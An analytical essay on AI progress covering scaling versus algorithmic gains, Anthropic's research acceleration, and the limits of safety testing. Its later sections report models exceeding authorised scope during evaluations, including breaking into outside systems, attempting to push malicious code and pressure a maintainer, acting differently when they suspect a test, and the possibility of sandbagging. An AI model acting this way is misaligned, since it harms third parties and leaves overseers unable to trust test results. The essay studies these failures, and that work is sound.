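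A lab forecasting a model's capabilities would have to state more than its loss, since GPT-4o and o3 differ in capability but are at almost the same point on the loss scale. The lab would also have to state how much RL the model would receive and how long it could work on each problem. OpenAI could make such a forecast now for a model at 0.69 by listing the tasks it expects the model to manage, then checking the list once the model exists. Pachocki doesn't name any tasks in his forecast, and he expects some of the new abilities to be of kinds that nobody yet knows how to test.

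## Whether progress comes from compute or from ideas

Models improve because developers use more compute or find better ways to use it, and scaling laws describe only the effect of using more. If most of the improvement comes from added compute, a lab can buy progress without understanding much. Otherwise, progress depends mainly on finding new ideas, and theory may or may not help with that.

### The view that scale runs out

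Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. He later co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because they knew roughly what their money would buy, while research might produce nothing. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expected a return to the age of research, with bigger computers.

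His two main reasons were that pretraining relies on a finite supply of internet text, and that models generalise much worse than people do, so users find them less competent than their test scores suggest. He added that good ideas had not needed the biggest computers of their day. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64.

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models only partly follow *The Bitter Lesson*. They use enormous amounts of computing, as the essay recommends, but they also depend on a great deal of human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, since experience doesn't run out. RL on checkable tasks partly does what Sutton wants, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But people still choose the tasks, and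 the model normally stops learning once the lab releases it.

Toby Ord's objection is about how much compute it takes to reduce the loss. Under Kaplan's 2020 law, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. That figure is too pessimistic because the law ignored irreducible loss, but the refitted Chinchilla formula still requires a large increase, 49 times the compute, to halve the reducible part.

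In October 2025, Ord argued that labs had been able to increase RL compute perhaps a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training because they had started from almost nothing, and that this could happen only once. A tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by 9% if RL takes 1% of the training budget, but makes it 5.5 times as large if RL takes half.

### GPT-4.5

The best evidence for these doubts was GPT-4.5. The midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates for its chips and running time imply that training took about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, roughly ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, against $10 for GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that the model would not beat reasoning models on benchmarks. Less than two months after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

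*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale. Epoch AI later used a rescaled version of this method to make the ECI. Below, "high" means that the model had a large allowance for reasoning.

| Model | Release | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
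| o1-mini (high) | September 2024 | 2.16 |
| o1 (high) | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 2.65 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, scored below o1-mini, a small and cheap model released five months earlier. Half a year later, GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5, about as much as frontier models normally gained in a year. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

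Still, GPT-4.5 gained almost twice as much over GPT-4o as GPT-4o had gained over GPT-4. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a LessWrong comment, attributes the disappointment with GPT-4.5 to its lack of long RL and to the hardware of the time. Labs could not easily serve very large models until 2026, when they finally had enough of Nvidia's newer systems, which link 72 chips closely together.

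Labs combined large models with long RL training that year, and the results counted against the idea that scaling had stopped improving models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessors, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the earlier trend on its own capability index. That trend had been rising 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only about a point above the trend. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall several times faster.

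Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, under half the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5, and some of them advanced the frontier. Sutskever was right that ideas would matter a lot, but those who took GPT-4.5 as proof that making models larger no longer helped were wrong.

### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time. If last year's methods needed 10^26 FLOP to reach some score and this year's need 2 × 10^25, efficiency has risen fivefold. Multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency gives effective compute, the amount a lab would have needed to match the result with the old methods. Some of the gain comes from better data, so a newsletter essay from Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" instead.

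The simpler way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute each year, and draw a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify, and some of these lines imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold a year. The other way is to fit an equation, which relates performance to compute and date, to many models at once. This uses more data but depends on the equation being right.

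Anson Ho and colleagues took the second approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about three each year. The 2025 study measured progress on the combined benchmark scale instead of by loss, and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it then separated the effect of more compute from that of better software, and found that labs needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

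Estimates for catching up with an earlier frontier are higher still, at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The first model to reach a new level often does so inefficiently, and later developers can copy its methods or train on its answers. Critics objected that the highest estimates start from models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The catch-up rate indicates how soon a smaller developer can match today's best model, but it doesn't measure how far improved methods advance the frontier.

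To compare ideas with compute, suppose that training compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency g times. Because the two multiply, their logarithms add, and the share that comes from ideas is

ln g / (ln g + ln 5)

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2024 study | 3 times | 15 times | 41% |
| Benchmarks, 2025 study | 6 times | 30 times | 53% |
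| Catching up, low | 16 times | 80 times | 63% |
| Catching up, high | 60 times | 300 times | 72% |

The difference between 3 and 60 is large, but the share from ideas stays between two-fifths and three-quarters. That share also depends on how fast compute grows. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up 60 to 80% of AI progress. If compute grows 5 times a year, a share of 80% would require efficiency to rise 625-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, a 16-fold gain would be enough. A lab that trained every model with the same compute would get all its progress from ideas, even if that progress was slow.

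These rates also help explain GPT-4.5's score. If effective compute grows 30 times a year while the frontier gains 0.55 units, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.37 units. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4. If it used ten times the compute, that would account for 0.37 of the gain, leaving only 0.12 for nearly two years of better methods. Had those methods multiplied effective compute by six each year, they should have added about 0.55. The estimate is rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute either model used. It suggests that the extra compute helped about as much as expected, and that GPT-4.5 missed most of the gain from new methods, especially long RL.

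The rate itself is much more uncertain than the table shows. The estimates that Epoch AI's essayist collected have error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. None fully captures improvements in the later stages of training, because labs publish little about the compute they use there. Parker Whitfill pointed out that one of the essayist's own papers assumed all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. Labs also train towards popular benchmarks, which makes the gains look more general than they are.

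The essayist's best guess is a tenfold gain per year across all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. This simple comparison implies a gain of 2 to 5 times per year, which supports the lower part of that range.

A tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency would still be strange if it came only from better algorithms. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should have been trained about a million times as efficiently, yet the two networks do not look that different. Better data probably explains much of the gain. Labs now filter their text heavily, rewrite some of it with other models, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. They can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early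 example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute.

The share of the total that comes from data is disputed. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* replies that comparisons between open model families, including Gopher and Cerebras-GPT, show a more than tenfold gain on one test of common sense without distillation or synthetic data. It also credits a newer optimiser, Muon, alone with about a twofold gain.

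### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives good reason to doubt that compute and ideas are separate inputs, as adding up logarithms assumes. Ho's 2024 study implied that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach's team ran ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time from a modern model. At small scale, the improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from the literature that all the others would add less than another factor of ten.

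They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read a text one token at a time, at several sizes. With 10^15 FLOP of training, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. If the advantage follows a power law through those two points, it grows as

C^0.42

where C is training compute. At 10^23 FLOP the advantage would be more than 10,000-fold. A lab that never trained anything larger than 10^15 FLOP would have seen a useful improvement, and only a lab that kept scaling would have seen a revolution.

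Using more careful extrapolation, Gundlach's team accounted for a gain of 6,930 times over those eleven years, or 2.23 times a year. Most of it came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. The Chinchilla correction was another contributor that grew with scale, because Kaplan's rule made models increasingly oversized as compute increased. Nobody corrected the rule until 2022, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests one reason is that the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large.

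The weak point is the extrapolation from experiments that used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP to models trained with 100,000 times more. The ablations also left out better data and the later stages of training. But the comparison of small and large runs does not depend on the last few orders of magnitude, and it shows that a method's value varies with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a lab has to test a method at many scales, because its advantage might be twofold at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold at 10^25. That is one reason experiments take so much of a lab's compute.

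It also matters for what happens if AI takes over AI research while the stock of chips barely grows. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI finds better methods, which make still better AI. In many models of this loop, the outcome depends on the ratio

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress speeds itself up if r is above 1, but the loop dies out if r is below 1, because each new idea is so much harder to find than the last. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. If past gains in efficiency came partly from scaling up old ideas, the numerator of r is too large for a world in which compute stays fixed.

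Davidson (2026) thinks the error is small, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* uses invented numbers to show why. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5 times. Because compute grows only threefold between the two measurements, it cannot inflate the gain as much as it did over the decade that Gundlach's team studied. Davidson asks labs to publish both numbers, which could settle the matter.

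In December 2026, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gundlach's result, because the two cover different periods and different kinds of progress. Gundlach's team studied pretraining up to 2023, a period when each generation of models used far more compute than the one before. Kaplan was describing years in which RL and data became much more important at Anthropic, whose models were often trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Gains that depend on scale should slow when compute per training run stops growing. If Anthropic's models kept improving anyway, something else was responsible, and Epoch AI's essayist thinks better data is the most likely explanation for the past year.

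"Dominated" also refers only to the compute that goes into one model. Anthropic's total compute bill has roughly quadrupled each year, and much of it pays for experiments to find and test new methods. A company's latest model can therefore depend on ideas that the company needed compute to develop.

### Where the ideas came from

Even if ideas account for more than half of recent progress, they may have come without any help from a theory of deep learning. The original papers describe how researchers found some of the most important ideas.

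Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper on machine translation. They wanted faster training. A recurrent network such as an LSTM must finish one word before starting the next, which wastes chips that can do thousands of operations at once. The Transformer kept attention, which earlier translation systems had added to recurrent networks, but dropped the recurrence. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight chips and used about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

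"Attention Is All You Need" contains one small piece of theory. Attention compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them pairwise and adding up the products. If the numbers are random with variance 1, the sum has variance d, so its typical size grows as √d. The paper suggests that large sums would leave almost no error signal to learn from, and it divides by √d to prevent this. Most of the other design choices came from trying alternatives. Translation quality was 0.9 points below the best setting with a single attention head (one set of comparisons per layer), and it also fell with too many heads.

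Later refinements came with even less explanation. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, tested several replacements for part of each layer. His paper doesn't explain why the replacements improved results: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." One of them, SwiGLU, became standard in large models.

Mixture of experts has an older and more mathematical origin. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed it in 1991 because, when a single network is trained on several different tasks, learning one tends to interfere with learning the others. They derived their training objective from a statistical model in which each expert accounts for some of the data, and tested it on vowel recognition. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues adapted the idea to add parameters without adding much computation, and built language models with up to 137 billion parameters. They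 found that the router kept choosing the same few experts, which then received more training and were chosen even more often. They corrected this by adding a penalty for uneven use.

They also conjectured that the router had to send each token to at least two experts, because otherwise it could not learn which expert was better. In 2021, William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer found that sending each token to one expert worked well. Researchers started from the theory behind mixture of experts, then used experiments to correct their reasoning about how to apply it.

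RL owes the most to theory. Suppose a model writes an attempt y with probability p(y), and a checker gives it the reward r(y). In 1992 Ronald Williams published a class of training methods based on the identity

gradient of the average reward = average of r(y) × gradient of ln p(y)

A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling attempts and making the better ones more likely. It does not require information about how the checker works, so the same method can train a model on mathematics and on software.

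The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO, a descendant of this method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model with no worked examples of reasoning and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. It reported in January 2025 that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model's solutions also became longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps without being told to.

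Williams's mathematics shows which direction increases the reward, but it did not predict that a language model would learn to reason at length. Zichen Liu and colleagues later found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the base model already re-examined its work sometimes, so RL had not created the habit from nothing. Experiments had already shown that the method worked, and the team used theory to improve it. They analysed the formula and showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to problems that are very easy or very hard.

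Most of the progress in data selection came from rules of thumb. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Jeffrey Li and colleagues searched for better rules by keeping the training procedure fixed and varying only the data. Their best filter was a simple classifier that selected text resembling helpful answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on a broad set of tests and took 6.6 times less compute to train. A filter's agreement with human judgments of quality was a poor predictor of how well the resulting model performed.

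Theory has also contributed to data selection. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to analyse a very simple network trained on a selected part of its data. They predicted that developers should keep the hardest examples when they have plenty of data and the easiest when they have little, and the results of experiments on images matched this prediction. Language-model developers, however, mostly choose their filters by trial and error.

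The compute-optimal split is the clearest case of an idea that came from measurement, since Hoffmann and colleagues found it by fitting curves to the results of hundreds of training runs. These histories fit LeCun's view of engineering better than the hope that theory leads the way. Researchers usually had a practical aim and an informal reason to expect a method to work, but needed experiments to find out whether the reason was sound. Maximal update parametrization is an important exception, because it grew out of the theory of very wide networks.

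### How much AI speeds up the search

If most ideas come from trial and error, anyone who can run more trials should find more ideas. AI systems now write much of the code for those trials. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other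 factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The public part of the case relies mainly on the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index (interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent unreleased models. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other labs tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

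Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. However, outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

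*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of progress would take much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Better methods are only one source of growth in effective compute. If they account for 53% of it and training compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve about 2.9 times as fast to double the total growth rate. Finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of each, and labour has to increase about eightfold. Allowing for acceleration from other causes, Cotra estimates an increase of 4 to 9 times, then raises this to about 10 because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

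Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model Kwa tried. Colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before agents began writing code. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast produce an overall gain of only 15 to 20%, for the same reasons that Cotra's required speed-up is so large.

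Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but divides the credit differently. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a lab has a strong reason to buy more compute for the tests. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Multiplying that by METR's 80% would give AI a direct share of 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is under half. One could credit AI with the rest as well, since the lab might not have bought the extra chips without it, but a lab that could not get those chips would not get the full acceleration.

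nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later than OpenAI, does not need AI assistance at all. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the frontier's earlier acceleration, in 2024, at 90%. Nobody credited that one to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. As nostalgebraist points out, the frontier did not double its pace twice and end up moving four times as fast. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, so a single cause would be the simpler explanation.

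METR's account is compatible with this, since METR grants that other factors did more in late 2025. The two accounts differ on why the faster pace has continued. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores moved to a steeper line when it scaled up RL and should stay on it as long as RL keeps producing gains, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI research assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. About a year of scores from one company is too little to tell a steeper line from an upward curve, particularly when reasonable analyses of those scores differ by a factor of more than two. The pace in 2027 should be a better test, provided Anthropic does not change its compute sharply at the same time.

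## Whether testing can stand in for understanding

The faster a lab improves its models, the more often it has to decide whether a new one is safe to use. Labs have no theory from which to calculate the answer, so they rely on measurement. They test a new model in many situations, count how often it misbehaves, train it again, add safeguards and monitor it in use. Supporters of this approach think careful measurement can serve many of the purposes that theory serves in other kinds of engineering.

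### The case for measuring

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of building AI depend on what builders and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also wants the law to require outside testing. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked for slower progress so that this work could keep up.

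Measurement is attractive because developers can use it to reduce a model's misbehavior without knowing the cause. After a failure, they build a test that reproduces it, change the training, and check on fresh cases that the failure has become rarer. Safeguards don't have to be perfect, because developers can combine them. If a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, a filter stops 90% of the attempts, and a monitor catches 90% of the rest, then one task in 100,000 ends in harm. This assumes that the filter and the monitor fail independently.

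After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, even though Sol ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products and its users would presumably have seen fewer such cases.

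In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones.

Amodei's argument concerns what careful developers could achieve, but even careful developers overlook things. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading for security specialists of the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its rating of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result.

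### What a clean result establishes

A single failure shows that a model can fail. Testing a model on a large sample of cases gives a failure rate for similar situations, and testing two models on the same cases shows which did better on them. None of this requires a theory, but it is hard to decide which other situations are similar enough to the sample for the failure rate to apply.

An engineer who parks 40 tonnes on a bridge and measures how far it sags can calculate roughly what 60 tonnes would do, because engineers have a theory of how beams bend and know where it stops working. Nobody has an equivalent theory for language models, so a tester can't calculate whether a model that respects limits on software tasks will also respect them while managing a company's accounts. In the o3 experiment, a different belief about the grader was enough to make a model that usually kept its promises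 break them most of the time.

Astra's clean record could therefore have more than one cause. Some of it could be luck, and a larger test would make that less likely. But more cases of the same kind would not distinguish a model that has learned to respect limits from one that has learned to recognize this kind of test, because both would score close to zero.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, both found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

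### When the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A little algebra shows when this matters. Let a be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it suspects a test, and b the rate when it does not. Let t be the share of tests in which it has the suspicion, and u the share of real tasks in which it does. Then

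rate in tests = ta + (1 − t)b

rate in real use = ua + (1 − u)b

Subtracting the first from the second gives

real rate − tested rate = (t − u)(b − a)

The gap disappears if the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real work (t = u), or if suspicion doesn't change what it does (a = b). Tests therefore mislead only when a model can tell them from real work and behaves differently as a result.

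Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, and suspects a test in 5% of real tasks.

| Share of tests in which the model is suspicious | Rate in tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 96% | 0.4% | 9.5% |

A lab that tested successive versions of this model would see misbehaviour fall by more than nine-tenths while users saw no change at all.

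Test awareness also shrinks the useful sample. When a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of cases, only about 40 of every 1,000 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't. Even if none of the 1,000 finds a failure, the model could still fail up to about 7% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If all 1,000 tests had been convincing, that upper limit would be 0.3%.

The 96% figure corresponds to t but doesn't give u, and a model that wondered about tests just as often in ordinary work would be no harder to assess. Considering that a task might be a test is also weaker than believing it is one, and many models may behave the same either way. The figure is a reason to distrust good results from that kind of test until someone measures the other quantities, but it is not evidence that the model was hiding anything.

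Test results can mislead even if the model is unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is a test, and that an implausible company name appears in 90% of tests and 1% of real tasks. When the model sees such a name, the chance that it is in a test is still only about 8%. But a model that behaved well whenever it saw one would pass 90% of the tests, and would need to behave well in only about 1% of its tasks. It could do this without planning to. If developers train a model on tasks full of implausible company names and penalise misbehaviour there, the names themselves may come to trigger good behaviour.

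Making tests more like real work should bring t closer to u. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on a simulated deployment that draws on the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. But ordinary work contains few chances to do something terrible. If a dangerous opportunity comes up once in a million tasks, a simulation of 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. Testers who want to see what a model does with such an opportunity usually have to invent it, and an invented opportunity is easier to recognise as a test.

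### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models took actions against real companies and people while being tested. These incidents show that a model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is normal in tests of what a model can do.

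The tests therefore no longer matched the testers' description. The models had some evidence of the mismatch, and Anthropic concluded that they discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search suggests that such cases were rare, but one had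 gone unnoticed for about seven months in records that Anthropic already held.

The misconfiguration and the model's behaviour were both necessary for the harm in these incidents, since a model that stopped on finding signs of a real network would have done no damage through the same connection. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", as quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but it later walked that statement back.

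An incident at AISI makes the point more clearly because AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, to match what a real attacker would have. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into real software and put pressure on its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

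AISI's researchers then rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why the model had done this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The results for other developers' models were similar but less marked.

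The model's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't seem to explain its misbehaviour, since it could answer correctly about the same situation and attack anyway. This weakens a common excuse for dismissing bad test results, that a model whose reasoning mentions a simulation would have taken more care in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects that nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same suspicion isn't comparable evidence of alignment, because the suspicion might well have produced it.

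UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of test design. By the start of October, the institute could resume most of its testing. The changes were clearly necessary, but they make measurement harder. A sealed environment is less like the settings where customers use the model, and it may give the model another clue that it is being tested.

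### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Labs combine results like these into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the models the company had by mid-July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating.

The argument for that rating has eight main claims. The first and most important is Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. Anthropic then considers misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain contexts. For each, it argues that the problem is unlikely, that the expected harm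 is low, or that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. Several of these arguments rely on Anthropic having looked for severe hidden misbehaviour and found none. That is good evidence only if Anthropic would have found such misbehaviour had it existed, so these arguments depend on the first claim.

Invented numbers can show how much a risk estimate depends on whether a model is good at hiding its aims during testing. If it is not, a clean test record might support a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous hidden aim, a 20% chance that it would then attempt something catastrophic, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the model is good at hiding, the clean record means little, and the three figures might be 50%, 50% and 80%, for a risk of 20%. A 10% chance that the model is good at hiding therefore raises the overall risk to about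 2.1%, which is 21 times the original estimate, even though the model is probably not good at hiding.

Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations. It acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness might be more common, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic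 had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their most damaging criticism was that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk provides little reassurance if the method cannot detect high risk. If an assessment would return "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.3. If it would return "low" in just 5% of high-risk cases, the same rating multiplies those odds by 18. Nobody knows the real percentages, because no lab has a set of frontier models known to be dangerous on which to test its methods.

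The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

Limited capability is a convenient basis for safety because testers don't need to know whether a model would attempt an attack that it cannot carry out. They still have to check that the model is performing as well as it can, since a model that deliberately underperforms (called sandbagging) will look weaker than it is. Limited capability also stops being a basis for safety once models improve enough to carry out the attack.

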